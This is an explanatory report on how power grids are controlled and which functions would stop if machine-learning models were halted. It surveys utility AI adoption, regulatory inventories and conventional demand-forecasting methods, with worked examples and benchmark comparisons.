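# Can Electric Grids Run Without Machine Learning?

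## How a power grid is kept running and what counts as machine learning

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines, substations and local wires that delivers electricity to homes and businesses. It stores very little energy of its own, so production has to match consumption from second to second. An organization called a system operator maintains that balance and keeps the transmission network within its limits. This job has always required prediction, because a large power plant can take hours to start. Many system operators now get some of their predictions from machine learning (ML), which is software whose behaviour is fitted to data rather than set by rules an engineer wrote. Neural networks are the best-known kind.

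Whether a grid could keep running without machine learning software depends on which decisions the software is used for and on what counts as machine learning. The choice of definition can change the answer from yes to no.

### From inertia to automatic generation control

All the generators in one synchronous grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency, nominally 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When consumption exceeds production, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; it rises when production exceeds consumption. Frequency therefore shows from moment to moment how well production matches consumption, and most of the fast controls on a grid respond to it.

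| Timescale | Function | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | Inertia | Physics |
| Under a second to about a minute | Governors, protective relays | Fixed logic in local devices |
| Every few seconds | Automatic generation control | Fixed logic in the control room |
| Tens of seconds to minutes | State estimation, contingency analysis | Network equations, then a person |
| About every five minutes | Economic dispatch | An optimization solver, given a forecast |
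| A day ahead | Unit commitment | An optimization solver, given a forecast |
| Weeks and longer | Maintenance planning | People, using network studies |

Inertia needs no controller at all. The rotor of a large generator is a heavy spinning mass, and when a plant somewhere else fails, the remaining rotors give up some of their stored energy and slow slightly. That leaves a few seconds for other responses to start. Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics and lack this direct coupling. Some of them imitate it with sensors and control software, with what NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) calls varying degrees of success. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the continent's high-voltage grid.)

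Governors, which control turbine speed much as cruise control does a car's, act next. A governor's main setting is its droop, the percentage change in frequency that would call for the unit's full output. A typical droop is 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz system. On NERC's figures, losing 1,000 megawatts (MW) of generation in Texas lowers frequency by about 0.148 Hz. That is roughly a twentieth of 3 Hz, so a 500 MW unit with spare capacity would add about 25 MW. The actual increase is slightly smaller because governors ignore frequency errors below a set threshold. None of this requires outside communication. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) attributes this entire first response to local, device-level controls and to motors, which draw less power as they slow.

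In one event in Texas, the grid lost a 759 MW source and frequency fell by 0.118 Hz. Slowing motors cut demand by about 178 MW and governors raised output by about 581 MW, which together covered the loss. If they had fallen short and frequency had dropped to a set value, under-frequency relays would have disconnected preselected blocks of customers within seconds or less. Those customers would have lost power, but the rest of the grid would have had a chance to stabilize.

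Governors stop the fall in frequency without bringing it back to 60 Hz. That is the job of automatic generation control (AGC), a control-room program that sends raise and lower signals to selected plants. It works from a single number, the area control error (ACE):

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency) − meter correction

B is the frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that sets how much the area should help its neighbours when frequency is off target. NERC gives the example of an area with a bias of −50 that has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW while frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first term is −10 MW. The second is +5 MW, since frequency is slightly high and the area should be producing a little less. ACE is therefore −5 MW, which means the area is 5 MW short. Control centres repeat this arithmetic at least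 every six seconds, and only the choice of B involves any estimation or prediction.

### What the control room adds

AGC depends on measurements from the whole area, which arrive through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries readings from substations and plants to the control room and sends commands back. Most SCADA systems poll each point every two to six seconds. The readings cover frequency, voltages, power flows and the position of circuit breakers. They carry no time stamps, arrive with different delays and are sometimes wrong.

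The energy management system (EMS) is the software that interprets these readings. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) describes it as a control system that supports situational awareness, meaning the operators' understanding of what the grid is doing and what it may do next. According to Jay Giri's *Real-Time Grid Management*, AGC is the only closed-loop application in the EMS, meaning the only one whose output takes effect directly. The other applications mostly produce displays and alarms, and a person decides how to respond.

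State estimation turns flawed meter readings into one consistent picture of the grid, typically every 10 to 30 seconds. It starts from a model of which lines connect which substations and the electrical properties of each line. For any assumed set of voltages, the laws of circuits give the value each meter should show. The program searches for the voltages that minimize the sum of squared differences between expected and actual readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. A reading that still disagrees badly with the solution is probably faulty, so the program warns the operator. The same calculation estimates values for substations that have no working meter.

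Contingency analysis then uses this picture to predict what would happen if equipment failed. The program works through a prepared list of failures (a line, a transformer, a generating unit), removing one item at a time, recalculating the flows and flagging any overload or unacceptable voltage. Operators use the results to enforce the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single element. Suppose two identical lines feed a city and each can safely carry 500 MW. Setting aside short-term emergency ratings, the operator may send only 500 MW over the pair, because either line could trip and leave the other carrying the full load. Grids therefore run with unused capacity nearly all the time. This margin is meant to absorb equipment failures, but it also normally gives operators some slack when something else goes wrong.

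### Decisions that need a forecast

The controls described so far deal with the present, while economic dispatch sets how much each running plant should produce slightly ahead of time. It finds the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading the network. System operators typically run it every five minutes, though Giri gives an interval of about a minute for the version built into an EMS. An optimization solver calculates the dispatch, in many regions using the prices that plant owners have bid. The solver needs a figure for demand in the next interval, and it will run whether that figure comes from a neural network, a regression or an operator's manual entry. An inaccurate figure produces a poor dispatch, which AGC and the governors then have to correct.

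Unit commitment, the decision about which plants to start and stop, relies much more on prediction. Operators usually make this decision the day before, also with a solver, one that can handle on-or-off choices, start-up costs and minimum running times. The solver needs a forecast of net load (demand minus wind and solar output) for every hour of the following day. If that forecast is too low, the grid may need a plant that takes eight hours to start, and fast control cannot make it available sooner. This is partly why system operators hold operating reserve, capacity kept ready for forecast errors and sudden failures.

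Maintenance planning covers weeks and months. Every line and generator has to come out of service periodically, and planners choose dates when the rest of the grid can meet demand without it. They test each proposal on offline copies of the control room's network programs. A person makes the decision, although learned models can help predict which machines are likely to fail soon. Without those predictions, planners can still use inspection schedules.

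Losing machine learning would affect the fastest controls least, because they act on local measurements through physics or fixed settings and don't need a forecast. Learned models matter most for predictions from a few minutes to several days ahead, where there is time to collect data.

### What counts as machine learning

Forecasters have fitted equations to past demand for decades, and definitions of machine learning differ on whether this counts. The simplest example is linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits past data. It can estimate, for instance, how many extra megawatts a city uses for each additional degree of heat.

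The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) is the system operator for about 90% of the state's load. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists linear regression first among supervised learning methods, with demand forecasting as the example. But the paper's introduction contrasts the ML techniques ERCOT wants to adopt with "traditional approaches", which it says rely on historical data and linear models. A demand forecast made with linear regression therefore fits both categories. It is common to count linear regression as machine learning, and textbooks on the subject often begin with it.

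CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, draw the line elsewhere in their guidance on AI in industrial control systems, released on 3 December 2025 with the NSA (2025) and other partner agencies. They class regression as traditional statistical modelling and separate it from machine learning, which they describe as handling complex and non-linear relationships without explicit programming. Most engineers would agree with that distinction. But the agencies then count both as "artificial intelligence", along with rule-based automation such as ladder logic, the simple if-this-then-that programming that runs pumps, valves and switches in industrial plants. Such a broad category does little harm in the guidance, which concentrates on ML, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and AI agents. Using it in an order to switch off "all AI" would be very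 harmful, because the order would also cover ladder logic.

The EU's AI Act draws another boundary by regulating "AI systems". The definition of that term took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *What is an AI system*, lists linear regression among the tools that the guidelines exclude as mathematical optimization. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reads the exclusion more narrowly in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that linear and logistic regression fall outside the law only when they are used to improve an optimization. A utility's lawyer could probably argue either that the law covers a regression-based demand forecast or that it doesn't.

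Being fitted to data is not enough to make a method machine learning, because even the oldest parts of the system use fitted numbers. One is the bias B in the AGC formula. It is based on an area's frequency response, which NERC prefers to measure by observing how the area reacted to a number of disturbances over a year. State estimation is a least-squares fit, performed several times a minute, and uses the same basic mathematics as regression. Few people would call either machine learning. The bias is a single number that an engineer can check against the record, and state estimation fits present voltages to present readings through known physical equations, without learning any behaviour from past examples.

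Whether a grid can run without machine learning depends on what the term covers. If it covered everything the agencies call AI, stopping it would disable plant automation, AGC and the dispatch solver, and a modern grid could not operate in anything like its present form. If it covered only ERCOT's list, the controls and solvers would survive, but forecasters would lose even a spreadsheet regression. They would have to use methods such as copying the demand curve from a similar past day and adjusting it by judgement. Grids might well run that way, at a higher cost, but it is hard to think of a reason to impose such a ban. The useful definition is narrower than either of these but broader than the trivial one that covers only chatbots.

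### The full halt and the general-model halt

The main test case is the **full halt**, in which every neural network, tree ensemble (a model that combines the results of many decision trees) and similar learned model is off, including those inside purchased forecasts and vendors' equipment. Simple regression, optimization solvers and fixed-logic controls keep running. A regression counts as simple if it has a modest number of inputs chosen by an engineer and its coefficients fit on a page, so that somebody can check them for sense and re-estimate them with ordinary office software. An equation with thousands of automatically generated terms counts as a learned model, whatever it is called. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, but it separates the methods that staff can rebuild unaided from those they cannot, which is the distinction that matters in an emergency.

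In the narrower **general-model halt**, only large general-purpose models stop, along with the services built on them, such as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out office tasks. A long outage at a major AI provider would have this effect, as would a government order aimed only at the most capable models. A neural network trained on one region's demand history would keep forecasting. CISA and ASD's ACSC place language models mainly in business systems and predictive models closer to the equipment. In August 2025, ERCOT listed language models only among potential uses, but it already used tree ensembles and neural networks to forecast battery charge and large flexible loads. On that evidence, a general-model halt would have disrupted the Texas control room little in 2025. Adoption may have changed in the more than a year since then, so an operator should check again.

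A full halt would also affect lower levels of grid control, though how far is harder to establish. The two agencies note that some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as local anomaly detection and load balancing, and that vendors increasingly build AI into devices, including models that predict grid frequency. Even the fast, local layer may therefore contain some learned software that the system operator did not order and has not inventoried.

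## Finding where grid operators use machine learning

An assessor needs a list of the learned models running on a particular grid to judge what a full halt would stop there. Public lists are rare. The evidence consists mainly of a few surveys, some operators' descriptions of their own tools and, since September 2026, an order from New York's utility regulator that may produce better evidence. The evidence is limited and some of it is old, but it suggests that forecasting is the main use of machine learning on grids and that learned models control very little directly.

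### The NERC survey of 2024

The most useful baseline is a survey in a white paper that NERC published in November 2024. NERC received 47 responses and rated adoption of machine learning for each task from 0 to 5.

| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demand forecasting | 2.83 |
| Renewable forecasting | 2.20 |
| Predicting equipment failure | 1.76 |
| State estimation | 1.48 |
| Switching orders | 1.08 |

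A switching order is a step-by-step instruction for opening and closing breakers, for example to isolate a line before a crew works on it. No respondent had gone beyond testing machine learning for switching orders. The ranking is unsurprising, since a wrong switching order can kill a repair worker, whereas a poor demand forecast usually costs money, and reserves and the fast controls absorb much of the error. State estimation already has a method based on circuit equations, so a learned model has less to add.

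Even the top score, 2.83, is only a little above the midpoint of the scale, and an average doesn't show how much respondents differed. Nearly all of them could have been partway to adoption, or about half could have relied on machine learning completely and the rest hardly at all. In the second case, a full halt would take away the main demand forecast at about half of these organizations.

The sample is small for a continent with hundreds of utilities. If individual answers typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, which would be ordinary on a scale of this length, chance could move each average by about 0.4 points either way. That would be too little to explain the gap between demand forecasting and switching orders, but it might explain the gap between equipment failure and state estimation. Organizations that answer a survey about machine learning may also be more interested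 in it than those that ignore it.

Two other findings matter more for a halt than the scores do. First, 28% of respondents agreed that they would not know what to do if the system did not work properly. That is about 13 people if all 47 answered, and with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 41%. Some of them may have had a colleague who did know, but even 15% would be a concern for equipment that a control room relies on every day.

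NERC also interviewed operators and found that some were using machine learning tools without knowing it. The survey scores may therefore be too low, since respondents could not report tools they did not recognize. The respondents' likely enthusiasm would push the scores up, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

### Other surveys and operators' own accounts

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed a wider area between late 2022 and early 2023. It had 109 participants from 26 countries, 58 of them system operators. CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the resulting brochure, gives no adoption rates. It does name five uses that the working group picked for close study:

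- renewable energy forecasting
- dynamic security assessment, which checks whether the grid would stay stable after a fault
- alarm management and reporting
- visual inspection of equipment
- congestion management

The group chose these tools for their maturity and the interest they attracted, so a tool's place on the list does not prove that operators were using it. Demand forecasting, which ranked first in NERC's survey, is not on the list, although the summary mentions elsewhere that operators can improve it with machine learning.

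*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts. Marot, who works for the French transmission operator RTE, also led the CIGRE group, so this is probably the same survey, and counting it twice would be a mistake. The roadmap concludes that system operators need to change how they do research and development to adopt AI faster without lowering their testing standards.

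Newer surveys disagree with each other. Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI* cites a 2025 figure from Itron that 41% of utilities had "fully integrated" AI, analytics and grid edge intelligence (roughly, smart meters and other devices close to the customer), up from 25% a year earlier. The figure combines all three, so it doesn't show how many utilities use machine learning or whether they use it in control rooms. Itron sells meters and grid software, so it has an interest in reporting rapid adoption.

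The International Energy Agency (IEA) surveyed energy companies for a 2026 report and found that their deployment of AI was slow and fragmented. The obstacles included a lack of digital skills, scattered data and worries about cybersecurity, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Energy companies are a broader group than grid operators, so the survey doesn't settle the matter either, but its findings are closer to what system operators write about themselves.

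In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest wholesale power market in the United States, described its work with AI as exploration and experimentation and expected the benefits to take time. In August 2025, ERCOT said its adoption of AI was slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see how a model reaches its results. ERCOT had hired mainly for power-systems experience, and few of its staff were prepared to build machine learning tools.

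A reader of ERCOT's paper could also easily overcount the uses of machine learning. According to one sentence, ERCOT has already deployed it for "market anomaly detection", meaning the search for wrong prices, but the details that follow describe a tool still in development and a rule-based check that does the searching. Long tables elsewhere in the paper match algorithms to possible uses, such as frequency control and unit commitment, which could easily be mistaken for current practice. IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* carries a similar risk. Its estimate that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines comes from a 2035 scenario in which companies overcome many of today's barriers. An inventory should record whether each tool is in service, on trial or only proposed.

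By late 2026 the pattern had apparently changed little. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and set maintenance priorities, but that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. That is also a problem for an inventory, because an assessor would normally check a log to confirm where a model's output goes. Because AI has improved so much since 2024, a new survey repeating NERC's questions would be more useful than any of these accounts.

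### New York's order for a complete inventory

New York may soon provide better data. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that the state's Public Service Commission launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. The commission did not know how much AI the utilities were running, so it is requiring them to file "a complete inventory" of their AI uses and the policies and procedures that govern them. It will compare those procedures with common frameworks for governing AI.

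The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that reports are due twice a year, the first after 60 days, around mid-November 2026. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide its inventory. No filings had appeared in news coverage by mid-October. An assessor of a New York utility should look for its filing first.

The order requires utilities to give the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. This is very useful because the labels nearly separate the tools that only a full halt would stop from those that a general-model halt would also stop. But they don't separate simple regression from larger learned models, so an assessor would still have to ask about each entry under classical machine learning.

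The order defines an AI system very broadly. The definition, as quoted in Walton's Utility Dive article, covers machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet regression, the dispatch solver and AGC. A cautious utility might list all of them, while a less cautious one might list only its neural networks. The first inventory would then be longer because of legal caution, not necessarily because the utility uses more machine learning.

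Most of the uses of AI known so far among New York's utilities are outside the control room. Utilities use it to predict outages and electricity use. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, applies it to customer service, inspections, mapping and early signs of equipment trouble. National Grid's GridCARE system helps free up connection capacity for large customers, and the New York Power Authority analyses drone data to manage trees near its lines. Losing most of these tools would slow work down but wouldn't affect that day's balance between electricity production and consumption.

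The order also likely leaves a gap, because it is addressed to utilities. The New York Independent System Operator, which answers mainly to federal regulators, decides a day ahead which of the state's power plants will run and dispatches them every five minutes. Even complete filings from the utilities could therefore leave out the forecasts that matter most to a full halt.

Self-reporting has missed AI systems in New York. State agencies listed their systems for an inventory published on 30 December 2025, but several high-profile programs were missing, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). If agencies can overlook well-known programs, a utility can overlook a small model inside a vendor's forecasting package.

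Connecticut may conduct a review like New York's. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel asked its utility regulator for one in October 2026. They want utilities to state each system's objective and level of human oversight, and they want the review to cover load forecasting, grid operations and outside vendors. Those questions are more useful to anyone preparing for a halt than the ones New York is known to have asked.

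### Europe, Asia and Australia

European sources describe plans more than systems in service, so they don't show which grid functions would stop in a country such as Belgium without machine learning. ENTSO-E (2025), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, called for the safe deployment of AI tools in its response to a European Commission consultation. ENTSO-E's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists network planning, operations and asset monitoring as areas that AI may cover. Global Transmission's *AI Transforming Grids*, a trade overview, expects control rooms to use AI first for routine reports and network analysis, and later to support operators' decisions.

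Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) collected data from European distribution system operators, the companies that run the local, lower-voltage networks. Their report for the European Commission's research service covers how these companies are implementing the AI Act. The report is a sensible source of European examples, although a company's legal duties under the Act don't show how much its control room depends on an AI tool.

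Britain, Australia, India and China all had members in the CIGRE working group, which shows interest among engineers there. But the group's summary doesn't break its survey down by country, and NERC's survey covers only North America, so neither is evidence that one of these four countries is ahead of another. An assessor in any of these countries has to start from the grid operator's own documents.

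Claims that AI already dispatches power in China need particular care because they can mean different things. A learned model may forecast demand for an ordinary solver, or propose a schedule that the solver then checks. A language model may answer a dispatcher's questions. Or a learned model may send output instructions to power plants with no person in between. Only in this last case would halting machine learning remove the dispatch function itself.

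Press releases and conference talks usually don't make clear what role AI plays in dispatch. The dispatch centre's operating procedures could, if they state what issues the instructions and who can override them. It would also help to know how many plants and hours the system covers, and what the control room does when it is unavailable. Until a primary source provides these details, it is safer to treat AI dispatch in China, and similar claims about any other country, as unconfirmed.

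### Finding the models that nobody listed

Tracing each control-room decision back to its inputs works better than asking staff which AI tools they use, because asking will miss some tools, as NERC's interviews showed. For each decision, the assessor lists every number it depends on, finds out what produced each one, and does the same for the inputs until everything is traced to a meter, a fixed rule or a person.

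The plans of Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, show why an inventory has to trace a demand forecast's inputs back to the weather model. In September 2026 the utility announced that it would use Google's WeatherNext 2, a learned weather model, to improve its demand forecasts, as Utility Dive reported. The utility estimates that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW. If a utility in this position calculated demand with a simple regression, the regression would keep running in a full halt but would lose its temperature input. An inventory that recorded only "regression" would miss this dependence on the learned weather model.

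Santee Cooper has relied on traditional weather models until now, so it can return to them if it keeps that data feed. It is also taking several hundred licences for Google's Gemini Enterprise, a general-purpose product. An order against general-purpose models would stop the Gemini tools but not WeatherNext. A failure of Google's cloud services might stop both, so the inventory should list the supplier as well as the type of model.

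Learned models can also come in an EMS upgrade, or in the firmware of a controller that the utility bought as ordinary equipment. In these cases, the assessor has to ask the vendor three questions in writing. Does any part of the product, or any of the data it receives from others, come from a learned model? Will the product run with that model off, and what does it do instead? Can a software update add a model without notice? A vendor that can't answer the second question probably hasn't tested the product with the model off.

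The assessor can then check the answers against purchase records, cloud bills, the utility's press releases and conversations with the staff on shift. Press releases help because marketing departments like to mention AI even when engineers think of the same product as a forecast. The list also needs a date and an owner, since one software update can make it wrong.

### Four questions about each use

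**How is the output used?** The inventory should have three categories: the model controls equipment, it feeds another program, or a person reads its output and decides. Many forecasts belong in the second category. They go into a solver, which turns them into instructions for power plants while an operator watches. Calling this "human in the loop" would overstate the operator's role if the operator rarely changes the number. For this category, it is also worth recording whether an operator can enter a replacement figure and whether anyone has done so recently.

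How soon the loss of a model would matter depends on when someone next needs its output, and the model's speed is a poor guide to that. ERCOT's forecasts of battery charge and large flexible loads update every hour and cover periods from two hours to a week ahead. If they stopped, the last week-ahead forecast would still be of some use the next morning, but the two-hour forecast would be out of date. If a model is part of a controller that acts within a second, its replacement has to be in place before the model is lost.

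**Who hosts the model?** The model may run in the control centre, on a vendor's servers or on a public cloud. A model on the operator's own computers can keep running if the internet connection fails or the vendor goes bankrupt, but a legal order to stop would still apply to it. ERCOT says that NERC's cybersecurity standards limit its use of cloud services, and that the definitions in those standards may need revision before protected equipment can move to the cloud. These limits probably keep some control-room models on site, but a vendor may still calculate a forecast elsewhere and send it in as data.

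Each inventory entry should name the conventional method that would replace machine learning, whether it is installed, and who can run it on a night shift. "Manual process" is too vague. In 2025, ERCOT's rule-based price check was still running while the machine-learning version was in development, so a fallback was available. The rule-based check worked, though it was slow and error-prone, and some problems went unnoticed for more than six months. Once an operator retires the old version, the entry lists a method that somebody would have to rebuild. Only a test can show whether the replacement works in practice.

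The table below applies these questions to eight uses. The entries come from different organizations, so they don't describe any single grid. The conventional methods are starting points, and an assessor would replace each general entry with the names of a specific product, server and person.

| Use | Status | Where the output goes | When the loss would matter | Host | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
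| Demand forecast | Most widely adopted use in NERC's survey | Commitment and dispatch solvers | Minutes to a day | Operator or vendor | Regression, similar past days |
| Wind and solar forecast | Second in NERC's survey | Commitment and dispatch solvers | Minutes to a day | Operator or vendor | Weather forecast and plant data |
| Weather forecast | Planned at Santee Cooper, September 2026 | Demand forecast | Hours to days | Google | Physics-based weather models |
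| Battery charge forecast | In use at ERCOT, August 2025 | Staff displays | About two hours | ERCOT | Charge readings and owners' schedules |
| Check for wrong market prices | In development at ERCOT, August 2025 | Market analysts | Days or longer | To be confirmed | Existing rule-based check |
| Equipment-failure prediction | Early adoption in NERC's survey | Maintenance planners | Weeks to months | Operator or vendor | Inspection schedules |
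| Switching orders | Nobody past testing in NERC's survey | Control-room staff | Minutes to hours, if adopted | To be confirmed | Orders written and checked by staff |
| Models inside industrial controllers | Present in some modern devices | May control equipment directly | Possibly under a second | The device itself | Fixed settings, if the vendor kept them |

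## Forecasting demand without machine learning

A full halt to machine learning would cause trouble early in demand forecasting, its most widely adopted use in NERC's survey. But demand forecasting also has the oldest conventional methods. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers were forecasting load (their usual word for demand) in the 1940s. Grid operators could still forecast demand without learned models, but how much worse their forecasts would be is an open question.

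### What goes into a forecast

Most of a demand forecast comes from the calendar, the weather and recent load. The calendar gives the hour, the day of the week, the season and any holiday. Temperature is the most important part of the weather, though humidity, wind and cloud matter too. Recent load shows whether people are using more or less electricity than expected from the calendar and weather.

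How much each input matters depends on the grid. Kirk-Davidoff compared several grids in *Probabilistic Net Load Forecasting Using Machine Learning* and found that temperature mattered most in one. In another, with a warm climate, the hour and the day of the year mattered most, followed by sunshine and dew point. Sunshine matters because rooftop solar panels reduce the demand the grid has to meet.

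*Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Anastasio, 2020) describes the routine that PJM, a large US system operator, repeats every hour. The software collects new load readings, weather readings and forecasts, and estimates of rooftop solar output. It then runs a set of forecasting models and shows the results to the operators, who use their experience to adjust the figures for today and tomorrow. Once a day, PJM also runs a "backcast", which repeats the forecast using the weather that actually occurred. Any error that remains in the backcast came from the demand model, and the rest of the original forecast's error came from the weather forecast.

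The daily timetable leaves staff some time to make a forecast by hand. PJM posts its forecast for the next day at 10:15 a.m. and uses an updated one at 2:15 p.m. to check that enough plants will be running. If the models stopped at 8 a.m., staff would have about six hours before that check. The day-ahead market, which closes at 11 a.m., doesn't use PJM's forecast because buyers state how much power they want. But buyers need their own forecasts, and a full halt would stop their machine-learning models too.

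### How PJM and MISO forecast demand

PJM (2023) forecasts load for ten zones, seven days ahead, from a weighted average of three vendors' weather forecasts. It calls this one of its first applications of machine learning. Its overview describes eight kinds of model:

| Kind of model | Number | After a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 4 | Stop |
| Similar-day matching | 2 | Keep running |
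| Weighted blends of other models | 2 | Lose most of their members |

*Load Forecasting Overview* (Anastasio, 2018) reports that two blended forecasts perform best on average. One combines two neural networks with a similar-day match. The other combines the first blend with two more neural networks and PJM's own similar-day lookup. If all machine learning stopped, only similar-day matching would remain in either blend.

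PJM's operators also choose among the models according to the day. For holidays they use the similar-day lookup, which a halt would not affect. For sudden weather changes and extreme temperatures they use two of the neural networks, which PJM would lose in a halt.

PJM's five-minute forecast, which is used in economic dispatch, uses no machine learning. It is a cubic spline, a smooth curve that joins the latest load readings to the hourly forecast. But the hourly forecast comes largely from neural networks, so if all machine learning stopped, someone would have to replace that forecast before the spline could work properly.

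Since 2013, MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has used linear regression for its five-minute forecast and neural networks for its seven-day forecast. A full halt would remove the seven-day forecast but leave the five-minute one, provided that the regression takes no inputs from the neural networks, which an assessor would need to check.

Some utilities have depended on neural networks for much longer. *An implementation of a neural network based load forecasting model*, an engineering paper from 1994, describes one built for the control centre of the Californian utility PG&E. Its developers paid particular attention to holidays, heat waves and cold snaps, which are still the hard cases. One paper can't show how common such systems were, but a utility could have been using a neural network for over thirty years. An engineer who was 30 in 1994 is now 62, so a utility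 may still own its software from before the neural network but have nobody left who has run a shift with it.

### Similar days, regression and smoothing

The simplest conventional method is to find a past day of the same type as tomorrow, in the same season and with similar weather, and use its load as the forecast, with adjustments. PJM picks its summer matches with an index that combines temperature and humidity. ERCOT classifies a similar method, k-nearest neighbours, as machine learning. In a full halt to machine learning, k-nearest neighbours should count as conventional, since the operator can look at the chosen day and reject it.

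Regression uses many past days at once. The relationship between load and temperature is roughly V-shaped, because people use electricity for both cooling and heating, so a single straight line fits badly. Kirk-Davidoff, Smith and Diaz (2023), in *Persistence of High Net-Load in High Renewable Grids*, used a function that rises above 68°F and below 60°F and stays flat in between. For an invented utility, a regression of that shape for load at 5 p.m. might be:

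Load = 3,000 + 100 × (degrees above 68°F) + 40 × (degrees below 60°F) − 300 × (1 on a weekend or holiday, otherwise 0)

The result is in megawatts. The slope of 100 MW per degree matches Santee Cooper's estimate. A full forecast needs 24 such equations, one for each hour of the day. With ten zones, as at PJM, that makes 240, which an ordinary spreadsheet can handle.

Exponential smoothing adds the information from recent load. It keeps a running average in which older values count for less and less:

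New average = a × latest value + (1 − a) × old average

The constant a lies between 0 and 1. Forecasters can smooth the load itself or, as here, smooth the regression's recent errors and add the result as a correction.

Suppose that on Wednesday morning a forecaster needs to predict demand for 5 p.m. on Thursday, when the temperature is expected to be 90°F. That is 22 degrees above 68, so the regression gives 3,000 + 2,200 = 5,200 MW. The latest 5 p.m. reading, from Tuesday, was 120 MW above the regression's figure for that hour. The running correction had been 40 MW. With a set to 0.3, the new correction is 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 40 = 64 MW, and the forecast becomes 5,264 MW.

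The forecaster can check the forecast against a similar day. On a Tuesday three weeks earlier, load reached 5,010 MW at 88°F. Adding 200 MW for the two extra degrees gives 5,210 MW, which is close enough to the forecast not to cause concern. If the gap had been 500 MW, the forecaster would have looked for a typing error or a forgotten holiday.

Thursday turns out to be 91°F, and load reaches 5,390 MW. The forecast was 126 MW too low, or 2.3% of actual load, and the extra degree accounts for 100 MW of that.

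The usual summary of such errors is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE):

MAPE = average of (|actual − forecast| ÷ actual) × 100%

If the errors in three hours are 2.0%, 2.3% and 1.0%, the MAPE is about 1.8%. The MAPE doesn't show whether the forecast was high or low, although a low forecast is normally more dangerous. A good yearly average can also include a few hours with very large errors, so an operator preparing for a halt should look at the worst hours as well.

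### How much accuracy the learned models add

The comparison with the widest coverage is *Diagnosing Changes in Zonal Load Response to Temperature and Irradiance*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). It fitted a linear regression and XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, separately to each year from 2000 to 2023 in 75 US balancing areas. Both models used temperature, sunlight and the hour of the week. The purpose was to learn how each area's load responds to weather and how that response has changed. EPRI's public summary gives no error figures for either model, so it doesn't show which is more accurate, but it does show that fitting a regression for every area is practical.

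The best evidence on accuracy comes from a live competition that began in October 2026. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) runs dozens of models at 11:30 every morning, half an hour before the European day-ahead market closes, and locks the forecasts before anyone can know the outcome. The models therefore can't have trained on the answers, as they may have with older competitions and fixed datasets. The competition includes time-series foundation models, which can forecast a new series without further training because developers have trained them on large collections of data from many fields.

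The test of load forecasts covers Belgium, the Netherlands, France, and Germany with Luxembourg. The errors below are relative to the error from copying the load from the same time a week earlier, which scores 1.00.

| Method | Relative error | Available in a full halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of six learned models | 0.55 | No |
| Best single foundation model | 0.59 | No |
| Grid operators' own forecasts | 0.61 | Depends on the operator |
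| LightGBM (a tree ensemble), two years of data with weather | 0.69 | No |
| Linear regression on past load only | 0.83 | Yes |
| Same time last week | 1.00 | Yes |
| Linear regression on weather and calendar | 1.51 | Doubtful, as it has many inputs |
| Same time yesterday | 1.91 | Yes |

The entries didn't all run on the same days, so only the large differences mean much. A regression on past load alone had about 37% more error than the grid operators' forecasts and 21% more than LightGBM. The regression on weather and calendar did far worse than copying last week's load, even with two years of data.

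That failure doesn't mean regression forecasts poorly in general. Genov and colleagues deliberately kept their linear models simple and untuned, and this one apparently didn't use recent load as an input. Fitting straight lines to a V-shaped relationship may also have hurt its accuracy. A utility that built an emergency regression in a hurry could easily make both mistakes, and it would then be better off using last week's demand as its forecast.

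Exponential smoothing on its own also did poorly. The organizers entered it along with several other classical methods that use only a series' past values, then withdrew them all after two weeks because they couldn't compete on 15-minute data with 28 days of history. Exponential smoothing probably works better as a correction to a regression than as the whole forecast.

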